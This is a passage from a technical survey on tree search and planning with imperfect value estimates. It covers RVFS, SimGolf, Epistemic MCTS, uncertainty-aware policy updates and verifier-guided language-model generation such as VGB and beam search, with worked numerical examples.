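For ten steps, the factor H²³ alone is 10²³. A simulator running a billion episodes per second would need about 3 million years to run 10²³ episodes. With C_push = 10, four actions and ε = 0.1, the whole expression is about 4 × 10⁴⁴. But there are only about a million possible sequences of ten steps with four actions, so trying them all would take far less computation in a deterministic problem of this size.

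The theorem is about growth with the horizon H. Doubling H always multiplies H²³ by about 8 million. With four possible actions at each step, the number of action sequences grows by a factor of about a million when H goes from 10 to 20, but by a factor of about 10⁶⁰ when H goes from 100 to 200.

Much of the exponent of H comes from errors that add up over the horizon. The search has a bound proportional to H¹⁰/ε¹³, where ε is the accuracy of the values at each step. To limit the total loss, RVFS must replace ε with ε/(48H), which multiplies this bound by 48¹³H¹³. The bound above omits the constant 48¹³, which is about 7 × 10²¹.

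Mhammedi and colleagues did not try to make these upper bounds tight, so RVFS might need far fewer episodes in practice. They leave experiments to later work, and the theorem gives no usable estimate of how many episodes are needed.

### SimGolf and the double-sampling problem

SimGolf, from the same paper, is the algorithm behind the earlier result that local access, low coverability and a class containing Q⋆ are enough. It needs weaker assumptions than RVFS and has a much better bound.

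SimGolf adapts GOLF, the online algorithm that maintains a confidence set of value functions. Both algorithms keep the functions with small Bellman errors on past data. A function's Bellman error is small when the value it gives each action is close to the backup computed from its own values at the next step. This error is hard to estimate when outcomes are random.

Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. The correct function gives the action a value of 5, so its Bellman error is 0. But after any single try, the next state is worth 5 more or 5 less than predicted, so the observed squared error is 25. A wrong function that gives the action a value of 7 and both next states a value of 5 has an observed squared error of only 4, so a learner that minimized observed squared error would select the wrong function.

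In general, the expected squared error from one sample is

(true Bellman error)² + variance of the target,

and the variance depends on the function under evaluation. Two independent next states from the same action would solve the problem, because the product of their two errors averages to the squared Bellman error. This is why researchers call it the double-sampling problem. An online learner that never sees the same state twice has only one sample. GOLF corrects the bias without a second sample, but for this it needs Bellman completeness.

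SimGolf resets to the same state and tries the action K times, then compares the function's value with the average target. Averaging divides the variance by K. With 100 tries, the correct function in the example has an expected squared error of 0.25, while the wrong one still has 4. The same samples can be used for every function in the class.

In each round, SimGolf selects the function in its confidence set that promises the highest reward from the start and follows its greedy policy for one episode. If the set contains Q⋆, this promise is at least the optimal reward, up to sampling error. For a function g with greedy policy π,

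promised reward − actual average reward = Σ over h of E[ g_h(x_h, a_h) − backup of g_{h+1} at (x_h, a_h) ],

where π generates the states and actions. A policy that falls well short of the promise must therefore pass through states where g has a large Bellman error. SimGolf collects data in those states, and the new data can exclude g. When coverability is low, this cannot happen too often in substantially new places.

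| | SimGolf | RVFS with imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Low coverability | Low pushforward coverability |
| Function class | Contains Q⋆ | Contains V⋆ and the optimal policy, with an action gap, or the values and greedy improvements of all policies |
| Episodes | H⁵ · C² · ln(size of class/δ)/ε⁴ | H²³ · C⁸ · A/ε¹³ |
| Computation | No known efficient method | Convex optimization over functions |

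With H = 10, C = 10, ε = 0.1 and a logarithmic factor of 20, SimGolf's expression is about 2 trillion. SimGolf also covers the television example because it requires only ordinary coverability.

At every step, SimGolf must find the most optimistic function that satisfies the constraints from all past data. Nobody knows how to do this efficiently for a general function class, and some versions of the problem are provably hard. RVFS avoids this global search by testing and refitting one step at a time. Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture that low coverability and a function class containing Q⋆ would not be enough without resets.

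### Comparison with AlphaZero

Mhammedi and colleagues describe RVFS as a provable counterpart to AlphaZero. In their view, AlphaZero explores with simple bandit-style heuristics that were not designed to handle the distribution shift that arises when actions have long-term effects.

An action passes RVFS's test only when the value functions that are plausible given the data assign it similar values, no matter how often the search has visited it. By contrast, AlphaZero's selection rule, PUCT, shrinks an action's exploration bonus as visits increase, even where the network's values are wrong. RVFS would also test the unfamiliar actions that misled plain search in Hallak and colleagues' Atari experiments.

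AlphaZero's self-play can correct overestimates that the bonus does not. It is much less effective when a good move's estimated value is too low, because the program may never play that move. RVFS tests that move too, provided its greedy policy reaches the state where the move is available.

The guarantee also does not carry over to the games AlphaZero plays. Mhammedi and colleagues' comparison of pushforward coverability, C_push, to a branching factor is misleading for deterministic games. In these games, C_push, like ordinary coverability, is at least the number of positions that can occur at a given step. If every position has b moves and no two sequences lead to the same position, that number is b^(h−1) at step h. RVFS therefore has a useful guarantee in some random environments with simple hidden structure, but not in chess or Go, which AlphaZero plays extremely well without a guarantee.

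Even when its conditions hold, the theorem covers only one agent in one environment with a fixed distribution of starting states. RVFS tests the states that its rollouts reach from those starting states and from its core pairs. A new opponent in a two-player game changes the transition probabilities, so the theorem no longer applies. An RVFS agent that had passed all its tests against ordinary opponents could still have wrong values in the ring positions that defeated KataGo. The guarantee would extend to the adversary only if the simulator included its replies and the search were run again.

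### Resets without value functions

Both algorithms combine resets with a class of value functions. Results from 2025 show that resets are much less useful to a learner that has only a class of policies. In agnostic policy learning, the learner must find a policy nearly as good as the best one in its class, even if the class contains no optimal policy.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that finding the best policy in a given class can take an impractical number of samples even with local simulator access, and even when the class contains an optimal policy. Adding policy completeness and unrestricted simulator access still does not give a sample bound that is polynomial in coverability. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) describes a case where coverability is constant but the number of samples must grow exponentially with the horizon. SimGolf has weaker simulator access but needs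 only polynomially many samples when coverability is low, because its value function class contains Q⋆.

A plausible reason for the difference is that a few samples can contradict a value function's predictions. If a value function gives an action a value of 7 and the average backup is 5, the learner can exclude that function. A policy only specifies an action, so to find out whether the action is good, the learner needs to know how well it could do afterwards, and in a large state space it may never see the resulting states again.

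Krishnamurthy and colleagues also consider a learner that can start episodes from a distribution that covers the state space well. Agnostic policy learning remains intractable with this kind of reset alone. It becomes tractable in block Markov decision processes if the learner can also return to any state it has seen and the distribution covers the next states of every state-action pair. Their algorithm uses both kinds of reset to build a small table of states and transitions that approximates the value of every policy in the class. It therefore needs no class of value functions, but it must be given the starting distribution, whereas RVFS and SimGolf explore to reach the states they need.

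## Can tree search use uncertainty estimates in practice?

RVFS's test is hard to compute for neural networks, so practical planners use estimates of epistemic uncertainty that are easier to compute. A tree search can carry these estimates from its leaves to its root along with the values. Experiments show that this helps agents find rare rewards. There is much less evidence that it protects a planner from wrong values in unfamiliar states.

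### Estimating a network's uncertainty

One common uncertainty estimate, which Dream-MPC also uses, is how much the predictions differ across an ensemble of networks. The networks are trained on the same data but usually start from different random weights.

Novelty measures depend on the input instead of the predicted value. In a small problem, the agent can count its visits to each state and set the uncertainty to 1/n after n visits. For larger problems, random network distillation uses two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its output on the state-action pairs the agent has visited. A large difference between their outputs suggests that a pair is new.

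Novelty alone is not enough for a value function, because a familiar state can lead to unfamiliar ones. The uncertainty Bellman equation, which O'Donoghue and colleagues proposed in 2018, therefore trains a network to predict

u(s, a) = η(s, a) + γ² · u(s′, a′),

where η is the novelty of the immediate step. The discount factor is squared because u is a variance. With γ = 0.995, a completely new step with η = 1 still adds 0.90 to the uncertainty ten steps earlier.

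A network can also learn to predict its own errors. KataGo has an output that predicts how far its value for a position will differ from the search's values over the next few moves, and its search gives less weight to leaves with a large predicted error. If one leaf has a value of 0.9 and a predicted error of 0.3, and another has a value of 0.5 and a predicted error of 0.1, weights inversely proportional to the errors give an average of 0.6 instead of the unweighted 0.7. The weighting should help in fights that end within a few moves. It is unlikely to help with the ring positions, because KataGo's values a few moves later were usually just as wrong, so there was little difference to predict.

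None of these estimates has the guarantee of a confidence set, whose width is the range of predictions across every function that fits the data. An ensemble contains only a few such functions, so its range can be much narrower. A novelty score has no fixed relation to the error in a value, since a position can be new in ways that don't affect its value. A network that predicts errors is trained on the same limited data as the value network.

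### Carrying uncertainty up the tree

Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, store a variance with every leaf and back it up along with the leaf's value. If a simulation takes T steps from a node to a leaf, the variance of the total it returns is

Σ γ^(2j) · Var(reward at step j) + γ^(2T) · Var(value of the leaf), with j running from 0 to T − 1.

When the planner knows the rewards exactly, as in chess, only the last term remains. The formula assumes that errors along the path are independent. If they may be correlated, adding standard deviations instead of variances gives an upper bound.

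A move's uncertainty σ(s, a) is then the average standard deviation over all the simulations that passed through it. It does not shrink as the number of leaves grows. The same network evaluates every leaf, so Oren and colleagues allow for the worst case, in which all the errors are perfectly correlated. Their bound holds because the covariance of two quantities is at most the product of their standard deviations.

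The main difference from the exploration bonus in AlphaZero's PUCT rule is that this uncertainty does not shrink with repeated visits alone. In the earlier example of a blocked position, if each leaf had an estimated standard deviation of 0.3, the move's uncertainty would still be 0.3 after 9,000 visits, whereas PUCT's bonus falls to 0.009. The uncertainty would fall only if the search reached leaves with more reliable values or the network learned from new data.

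The selection rule becomes

Q(s, a) + β · σ(s, a) + the usual PUCT bonus,

where a positive β draws the search towards uncertain moves. The ordinary policy prior could pull it back towards familiar ones. The agent therefore uses either a second prior, which it trains on the optimistic scores, or a uniform one.

With β = 1/√δ, the highest optimistic value over all policies is at least the true optimal value with probability 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, β is about 4.5. But the proof assumes that the planner knows the transition probabilities, has unbiased reward estimates with correct variances, and assigns the largest possible variance to every unobserved reward. A neural estimator does not ensure these conditions, and in the experiments β was a hyperparameter.

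### Experiments with rare rewards

Oren and colleagues tested the method on writing programs in Subleq, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps if the result is not positive. The agent writes a program of up to 10 numbers, choosing each in turn from 16 options. It receives a reward of 1 if the program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. The shortest known program that negates positive inputs has 2 numbers, and there are 256 candidates of that length. The shortest known program that copies its input has 6, which gives about 17 million candidates.

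On the copying task, agents with Epistemic MCTS found a correct program with much less experience than an AlphaZero baseline, averaged over 15 runs. One version measured novelty by counting visits to each complete state, including the program text. Another version succeeded much earlier by counting only the example input and output before and after running the program, so it treated two programs with the same effect as equally familiar.

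The other main test was Deep Sea, a grid in which the agent moves down one row at every step and chooses left or right. Only one path leads to the reward, and each step along it incurs a small penalty. On a 40 × 40 grid, an agent moving at random would find this path about once in a trillion episodes. The table gives the average number of steps before an agent first reached the goal in successful runs, with the share of runs that succeeded in brackets.

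| Transition model | Epistemic MCTS | Uncertainty added after search | No uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 10,539 (94%) | 22,801 (91%) | None (0%) |
| Learned, as in MuZero | 14,339 (100%) | 29,945 (57%) | None (0%) |
| Learned to predict the real next state | 15,241 (95%) | 22,497 (85%) | None (0%) |

The agents in the middle column ran an ordinary search and then added an uncertainty estimate for each possible first step. Backing uncertainty up through the tree roughly halved the time to the goal in the first two rows and reduced it by about a third in the last. However, the MuZero-style agents used a copy of the true environment, which a real agent would lack, to track the planned moves and count visits to the real states, so their measure of each step's novelty was exact.

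Both tasks favor deliberate exploration, because an agent learns almost nothing about the reward until it reaches it. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, Oren and colleagues claim only that their method can compare well with the baseline. They had not tuned β for those games, and the novelty measure was a poor fit.

### Optimism in training, caution in use

Optimism and pessimism suit tree search for the same reasons they suit a planner with a confidence set. Suppose the search scores each move by its estimated value plus β times its uncertainty. Move A has an estimate of 0.60 and an uncertainty of 0.02, and move B has an estimate of 0.55 and an uncertainty of 0.20. An optimistic agent with β = 1 scores them 0.62 and 0.75 and plays B. A pessimistic agent with β = −1 scores them 0.58 and 0.35 and plays A.

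If B is really worth 0.40, an agent that plays it in training loses 0.20 only until it corrects its estimate. If β stayed positive after training, the agent would repeat the mistake whenever the position arose. If β were negative in training and B were really worth 0.70, the agent would never discover B's true value.

In two-player games, a cautious search should also avoid uncertain positions when choosing the player's moves but give uncertain replies extra weight when the opponent chooses, because those replies could turn out worst for the player. If the search avoided uncertain positions on both sides, it would assume that the opponent avoids them too, whereas KataGo's adversary sought them out.

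Oren and colleagues propose a negative β for learning from fixed data but do not test it. Their experiments involve no opponents, and their agents ignore uncertainty when choosing actions during evaluation. The results therefore support optimism during training but do not show whether cautious play helps.

### Planning from a fixed dataset

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset has to be cautious from the start. Chen, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train an ensemble of K models to predict rewards and next states. Their planner initially gives each model a probability of 1/K of being correct. After every transition, it multiplies each model's probability by the likelihood that model gave the observed reward and next state, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

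Suppose two transitions in a row are each four times as likely under one model as under another. The first model's probability rises from 50% to 80% and then to 94%. The search makes the same updates along its simulated paths, so its plan accounts for what future transitions would reveal about the models. Each node stores a state and the model probabilities.

This helps only if at least one model is accurate. For regions where all of them may be wrong, the planner also subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step, proportional to the standard deviation, across the K models, of

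rᵢ + γ · E[ Q(s′ᵢ, a′) ],

where rᵢ and s′ᵢ are model i's predicted reward and next state. If two models give totals of 10 and 6, the standard deviation is 2, and with a constant of 0.5 the planner subtracts 1.

With enough simulations, the search's estimate comes within γ^d · ε of the optimal value in the penalized model, where d is the search depth and ε is the largest error at a leaf. That optimal value need not be close to the value in the real environment. More simulations also don't remove the leaf error, which remains in Shah and colleagues' bound for ordinary tree search too.

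Chen and colleagues train a policy on the search results, so the agent can act without searching. They report that their method significantly outperforms leading methods for learning from fixed datasets on 12 simulated robot tasks and three that involve controlling a tokamak, a type of nuclear fusion reactor. These comparisons are between complete systems, so they do not isolate the effect of the penalty.

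The penalty would not detect the errors that made KataGo lose. It uses the same Q function for every model, so it measures only disagreement about rewards and next states. If all the models predicted these exactly, as they could in Go, the penalty would be zero however wrong the values were.

### Giving uncertain values less influence

A planner can also respond to uncertainty by staying closer to its prior. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, study how an agent should update its policy when its value estimates contain errors. Their rule changes the probability of each action to

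π′(a) ∝ π(a) · exp( w(a) · A(a)/λ ), with w(a) = τ²/(τ² + σ²(a)).

Here A(a) is the action's estimated advantage, its value minus the average value under the current policy π. σ²(a) is the variance of the error in A(a), τ² is the variance expected among true advantages, and λ sets how close the update stays to π. The weight w(a) comes from Bayes' rule for normally distributed errors with mean zero, and it shrinks uncertain advantages towards zero.

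The table gives an example with τ² = 0.08 and λ = 0.1. The last column shows the factor that multiplies each action's probability before rescaling.

| Estimated advantage | Variance of its error | Weight | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 2.43 |
| +0.1 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| −0.1 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| −0.1 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

Under the new rule, uncertainty makes the agent slower both to adopt an action that looks good and to abandon one that looks bad. A pessimistic penalty would count against both actions. In small grid worlds with random errors of known variance, the new rule performed best, and pessimistic penalties did not improve the other rules. The new rule's lead was smaller when the value estimates were also biased.

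Oren and colleagues then added the rule to Gumbel AlphaZero, a newer variant of AlphaZero, and trained it on 9×9 Go with 64 simulations per move. Over five training runs, its rating averaged 108 Elo points above the baseline's, an expected score of about 65%. The difference grew to 277 points, an expected score of about 83%, when the network also predicted a separate value for each move. Adding this prediction made the baseline weaker, which fits the idea that the new rule handles noisy estimates better.

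They also compared search rules using one set of networks, in both 9×9 Go and chess. The new rule with the extra output was strongest at every search size from 8 to 256 simulations. Without that output, it lost its advantage at 8 and 24 simulations, possibly because they had tuned it at 64.

However, the Go program assumed that the variance of a move's value is inversely proportional to the move's visit count, rather than estimating epistemic uncertainty. Like PUCT's bonus, this variance shrinks with visits even where the network's values are wrong. The gain in strength therefore shows that treating each move's estimate separately helps, but not that the program can recognize unfamiliar positions.

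Oren and colleagues also measured value errors more directly. For 8,192 opening positions, they compared the predicted value of each move with the network's value for the next position. The variance of the difference was larger for moves that had received less search in training. After they adjusted for each position's average and spread, most of the differences followed a normal distribution, but large ones were more common than in a normal distribution. This comparison misses any error that both values share. If a network gave a losing ring position a 99% chance of winning both before and after a move, the measured error would be zero.

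### Are the estimates reliable far from the data?

An uncertainty estimate is most useful in states unlike the training data, which is also where a learned estimate is least reliable. Oren and colleagues guarded against this in Epistemic MCTS. At each leaf in Deep Sea, their search took the larger of the network's predicted uncertainty and

η/(1 − γ²),

which is the total uncertainty if every future step were as novel as the next one. With γ = 0.995, this multiplies the novelty by about 100, so a new step looks very uncertain even if the network predicts otherwise. The guard depends on the novelty measure, which they designed to be small for visited pairs and large for new ones. The high success rates with random network distillation suggest that it worked well enough on a grid. In Go, almost every middle-game position is new, so a useful measure would have to recognize which differences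 affect the result.

More data does not always solve the problem either. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, Shao and colleagues, 2024) studies models that are too simple to represent their environment. With enough data, an ensemble of such models can agree on the best available approximation and still be wrong. The agent therefore needs a measure other than disagreement within the ensemble to decide when to use its model, which is known as selective planning.

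Their agents learn action values from real steps and extend each real step with up to four simulated ones. Each number of simulated steps i gives a training target, and the agent averages these targets with weights proportional to exp(−uᵢ/τ), where uᵢ is the target's uncertainty and τ now controls how strongly uncertainty affects the weights. The target without simulated steps has an uncertainty of 0. If three targets have uncertainties of 0, 1 and 5 and τ is 1, their weights are 73%, 27% and 0.5%. When the model is very uncertain, it has almost no effect, and the agent falls back on Q-learning, which uses only real steps.

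In one test, an agent walks down a hallway and wins a prize if it arrives at the right moment. Two lights turn on when it wins. The right moment can be predicted from the last two states, but the model uses only one, so it gives each light an independent 1/3 chance of turning on and the prize a 1/9 chance. Without selective planning, the agent never learned a good policy from this model.

The obvious measure of uncertainty, the variance of the targets over many simulated futures, can fall sharply while the model is still missing the same information. With two lights, 40 simulations have a 99% chance of including a win, so the agent can detect the model's uncertainty. Talvitie and colleagues then increased the number of lights to ten without changing the task itself or what the model was missing. The chance of the prize under the model was now 1 in 59,049, and 40 simulations had only a 0.07%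 chance of including a win. Even the exact variance would fall by a factor of about 5,800. Agents that relied on this variance did worse than Q-learning.

Bounding-box inference avoids this failure by tracking the lowest and highest possible value of every quantity instead of its probability. A rare win widens the range as much as a likely one. With learned models, it beat Q-learning with both two and ten lights. With neural networks, its lead was smaller for ten lights, probably because the ranges widened at each layer and made the agent too cautious. In Acrobot, it did about as well as Q-learning, but it learned faster when a random, irrelevant input made the task harder to model.

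A bounding box, like a confidence set, describes extremes instead of typical outcomes. But its limits are learned from observed outcomes, so they can be too narrow where data are scarce. These experiments concern errors in a model's predictions, so they apply to errors in a value network only by analogy.

Uncertainty estimates that occasionally miss an error do less harm in exploration than in cautious search. An exploring agent that underestimates the uncertainty of one new state can still find others, and may return to the missed one later. A cautious search chooses the leaf with the highest score among many, so it tends to choose leaves whose value is overestimated and whose uncertainty is underestimated.

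The agent in the earlier example has one familiar action worth 1.0 and 17 unfamiliar ones worth 0.8, and its estimates for the unfamiliar ones have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. If it subtracts three standard deviations from each estimate, it chooses an unfamiliar action only about 0.2% of the time. If it underestimates that standard deviation as 0.05 for one of the 17, the chance rises to about 12%. With 306 similar two-step sequences, and the same proportion of them underestimated, the chance is about 90%. An adversary like the one trained against KataGo would make such underestimates more common, because it learns to reach positions that the planner misjudges.

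## Do the same errors arise when learned verifiers guide language models?

A language model can write better answers if a second network, called a process verifier, scores its unfinished answers and the scores guide what it writes next. The verifier does the same job as AlphaZero's value network, and its errors misdirect search in similar ways. Research on text generation has also produced a remedy that tolerates value errors instead of detecting them.

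### Writing an answer as planning

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt and the answer so far. An action adds a token or a longer step of reasoning, and the reward comes at the end, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The planner can predict the result of each action exactly, and it can return to any partial answer by saving its text. The language model is the policy prior.

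Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, define the value of a partial answer u as

V(u) = E[ τ(y) ], where the base model completes u to give the full answer y.

Here τ(y) is the score of the full answer. If τ is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, V(u) is the probability that the base model will reach a correct answer from u. It is the value of the base model's policy, not of the best possible continuation.

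The goal is to sample from the target distribution

π⋆(y) ∝ π(y) · τ(y),

where π is the base model. With a score of 0 or 1, this is the distribution of the base model's correct answers. A planner that knew V could sample from it directly by choosing each token t with probability proportional to π(t | u) · V(ut), where ut is the partial answer with t added.

In practice, V has to be learned. The base model completes many answers, and the verifier learns to predict their scores. This causes distribution shift, because the verifier trains on answers the base model tends to write and then steers generation towards others. Suppose an answer consists of 40 binary digits, the base model picks each at random, and only answers that begin with 20 zeros have a positive score. About one in a million of the base model's answers begins that way, so a verifier that is useless after the 20 zeros can still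 have an average relative error of about one in a million.

Rohatgi and colleagues use this example to show that a small average error on the base model's samples does not guarantee accurate sampling from the target distribution. In their version, one secret string makes up half of the target distribution. For some choice of that string, any method that uses only the verifier's scores generates it at most about once in a million attempts.

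### Small errors in long answers

Even a verifier that is nearly right everywhere can cause problems. Suppose the base model writes an answer of H letters, picking each at random from a, b and c, and the answer is correct if it contains no c. When H = 32, the base model needs about 430,000 attempts on average to write a correct answer. The true value is (2/3)^(H−h) after h letters without a c, and 0 after any c. A planner that uses this value never writes a c and picks a and b equally often.

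Now suppose the verifier's score is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is an a. The planner then picks a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε). This adds about εH/4 extra a's, while the number of a's normally varies by about √H/2, so the bias is easier to see in longer answers. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the total variation distance from the target, the largest difference in the probability of any event, is at least of order ε√H until it approaches its maximum of 1. With ε = 0.1, this distance is approximately as follows.

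| Letters in the answer | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 |

All of these answers are still correct. The error only makes some of them too common, which matters to someone who needs varied or representative answers but not to someone who needs a single correct answer.

In the second example, the error also lowers the reward. Each digit is 0 or 1, the base model picks them at random, and the reward is the share of 1s. The target distribution favours high rewards, so each digit is 1 with probability 0.73. The verifier gives each partial answer the value it had one digit earlier. This score is never wrong by more than a factor of 1.9, but it doesn't depend on the latest digit, so the planner picks digits at random and gets an average reward of 0.5. The verifier's next score does show whether the previous digit was a good choice, and a planner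 that could go back could use it.

### Backtracking as a random walk

Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, treats generation as a random walk on the tree of partial answers. At a partial answer u, it assigns these weights, where V̂ is the verifier's score:

- V̂(u) for deleting the last token;
- π(t | u) · V̂(ut) for adding token t.

The walk stays where it is with probability 1/2, which helps it converge. Otherwise it makes one of these moves, with probability proportional to that move's weight. At the start of the answer it can only add a token, and at the end it can only delete one.

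If the scores are exact, the weights for adding tokens sum to V(u), so the walk is equally likely to go forward or back. With the delayed verifier, it goes back in 65% of its moves after a 0 and 41% after a 1, so it removes 0s more often than 1s, although it adds them equally often.

Errors at partial answers change how long the walk takes and how much time it spends there, but not the proportions of time it spends at different full answers. If we multiply all the weights at each node u by π(u), the probability that the base model writes u, then adding a token to reach v has weight π(v) · V̂(v), and so does deleting that token. When weights are symmetric in this way, a random walk spends time at each node in proportion to the total weight of the moves from it. A full answer y has only one move, so its total weight is π(y) · V̂(y). If the algorithm uses the true score τ(y) for full answers,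 the proportions of time the walk spends at them match the target distribution.

The algorithm generalizes a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989 to turn approximate counting into accurate sampling.

### What the guarantee assumes

The main theorem assumes that the true scores of full answers are available and that V̂ is within a factor of 1 + ε of V at every partial answer. After about H²(1 + ε)⁴ steps, up to logarithmic factors, the walk is at a full answer with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H). Conditional on the walk being at a full answer, the distribution of that answer is as close to the target as desired. Repeating the walk until it ends at a full answer takes about H³ steps in total, which a modification reduces to H². For an answer of 1,000 tokens, H² is a million steps, compared with 1,000 for ordinary generation.

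A second theorem requires only that the ratios V̂/V and V/V̂ are at most 1 + ε on average, and it doesn't need the true scores. However, the number of steps grows as H⁵, and the theorem guarantees only that VGB produces typical target answers with at least δ/(48H(1 + ε)²) times their target probability, where "typical" excludes a share δ of the target distribution. These averages are over the target distribution, not the base model's samples, so low training error does not show that the assumption holds.

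VGB never tests or changes the verifier, whereas a planner with a confidence set looks for unreliable values and gathers data to correct them. If the verifier scores a partial answer at 0.99 when its true value is 0.01, the factor 1 + ε is 99, and the theorem's bound on the number of steps is 96 million times as large as with exact values. If the verifier scores a promising partial answer at 0, the walk can never reach it. An error as large as KataGo's in the ring positions would therefore make the guarantee of little use.

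But confidence sets would also work poorly for text. Adding a token has a deterministic result, so pushforward coverability is enormous, as in Go, and the bound for Recursive Value Function Search is useless. VGB does not need low coverability, but it relies on an assumption about the verifier that may be just as hard to satisfy.

### Brackets and Python tests

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on strings of balanced brackets. They trained a small language model on strings of 32 brackets, 80% of them square and 20% round, then asked it to complete a string that began with 16 round brackets. Such beginnings were rare in training, and the model completed this one correctly only 2.8% of the time. They trained the verifier on 10,000 of the model's completions. The table compares 3,000 completions from each method, generated without access to the true scores.

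| Method | Steps per answer | Correct | Different correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Guided sampling without backtracking | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Highest score of 4 candidates for each token | 68 | 86.8% | 79 |
| Highest score of 8 candidates | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Highest score of 32 candidates | 544 | 92.6% | 1 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

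VGB was much more accurate than guided sampling without backtracking and produced a similar variety of answers. Taking the highest score of 8 candidates was slightly more accurate still, but gave far fewer different answers. Going from 8 candidates to 32 lowered accuracy, as one would expect from maximization bias, though these results come from a single prompt. The version of VGB with momentum changes direction less often and so wanders less.

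A second test, with 12 prompts and the true scores of completed strings, compared the positions of opening brackets with those in the target distribution. VGB's error was lower than that of guided sampling without backtracking for every prompt, averaging 0.25 compared with 0.39. With momentum, this advantage disappeared. Drawing complete answers from the base model until one is correct gives exactly the target distribution, but took about 600 steps per answer compared with VGB's 416, so backtracking saved only about a third of the work on these short strings. In theory, the savings should be much larger for longer answers.

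The results with a real language model were more modest. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, wrote test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. VGB matched the target distribution of list lengths better than guided sampling without backtracking did, with an error of 70 compared with 92, a difference of about two standard errors. The two methods matched the types of objects in the lists about equally well, and about 37% of the lists were distinct with either method.

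VGB was more accurate on this task when the verifier used the average of the model's internal representations of all the tokens so far, but not when it used only the latest token's representation.

### Does wider search help?

Many systems use a verifier to search for one good answer instead of sampling from a distribution. Beam search repeatedly generates several continuations of each partial answer and keeps the b with the highest scores. Rohatgi and colleagues show that this can fail even with exact values, because V averages over the base model's continuations. Suppose an answer has 20 random binary digits. If the first is 1, the reward is always 1/512. If the first is 0, the reward is 1 when the last ten digits are all 0, and otherwise 0. A first digit of 0 then has a value of 1/1,024, so beam search discards all answers that start with 0, even with 512 beams, and ends with a reward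 of 1/512. Sampling from the target distribution gives an average reward of at least 1/3.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) tested two types of learned verifier with two 7-billion-parameter language models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on grade-school problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. An outcome value model estimates the probability that a partial solution leads to the right answer, while a process reward model estimates whether the latest step is correct. The process reward model is not quite a value function, since a step that only restates the problem is correct but makes no progress.

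They compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the model writes complete solutions independently. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one final solution is correct. With DeepSeekMath on MATH, coverage differed by the following percentage points, where positive numbers favour beam search:

| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
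|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 4, absent from training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search helped when it produced one solution but fell far behind when it produced 32. The gap was larger on levels absent from training, which fits distribution shift, although the language model had not trained on those levels either. Search also used more computation, because it generated eight candidates for every partial solution it kept.

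Coverage favours repeated sampling in that independent solutions differ more than beams that share a beginning. The extra variety is useful only if something, such as a proof checker, can pick out the correct solution. But Yu and colleagues also kept the number of final solutions at eight and increased only the number of candidates per step, which did not improve coverage and sometimes reduced it.

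They traced most failures to the verifier. In 77–89% of failed searches with the value model, the candidates at some step included at least one valid partial solution, but the search discarded every valid one. They counted a partial solution as valid if the language model reached the right answer from it in at least one of 4 or 16 attempts.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, apply maximization bias to beam search, as some of them had earlier done for Atari agents. They suppose that one candidate is correct and better than the others by Δ, and that every score has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. The highest score among n − 1 wrong candidates is then too high by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). Setting this equal to Δ gives their estimate of the largest useful number of candidates:

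n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

n̂ is only 2.6 when Δ = σ but 91 when Δ = 3σ, so a slightly better verifier could support a much wider search.

The tests used widths of up to 4, with 16 candidates per step, on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. The two scorers were a process reward model and perplexity, which measures how predictable the language model's text is under its own probabilities.

| Model | Change with perplexity, width 4 | Change with process reward model, width 4 |
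|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 0 | +3.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Mistral-7B | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |

The quality of the scorer clearly matters, and search with the better one helped all three models. The formula explains the losses less well. With Δ = σ and 16 candidates, the correct one has the highest score about 26% of the time, so even far beyond n̂, choosing the highest score beats choosing at random, which would be correct only 6% of the time. For search to do worse than random choice, the scorer must tend to rate wrong steps above correct ones or make larger errors on some candidates than on others. Unfamiliar actions had larger errors in the Atari experiments, and perplexity may give better scores to fluent but wrong reasoning. The process reward model's gains had not reversed at width 4, so the experiment does not show where its limit lies.

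### Random selection and calibrated scores

A search can rely less on its verifier by selecting partial solutions at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores. When Yu and colleagues did this, the share of steps at which the search kept a valid partial solution rose by about 2 percentage points on GSM8K and by 5 to 12 points on the levels absent from training. They did not report how this affected the final answers.

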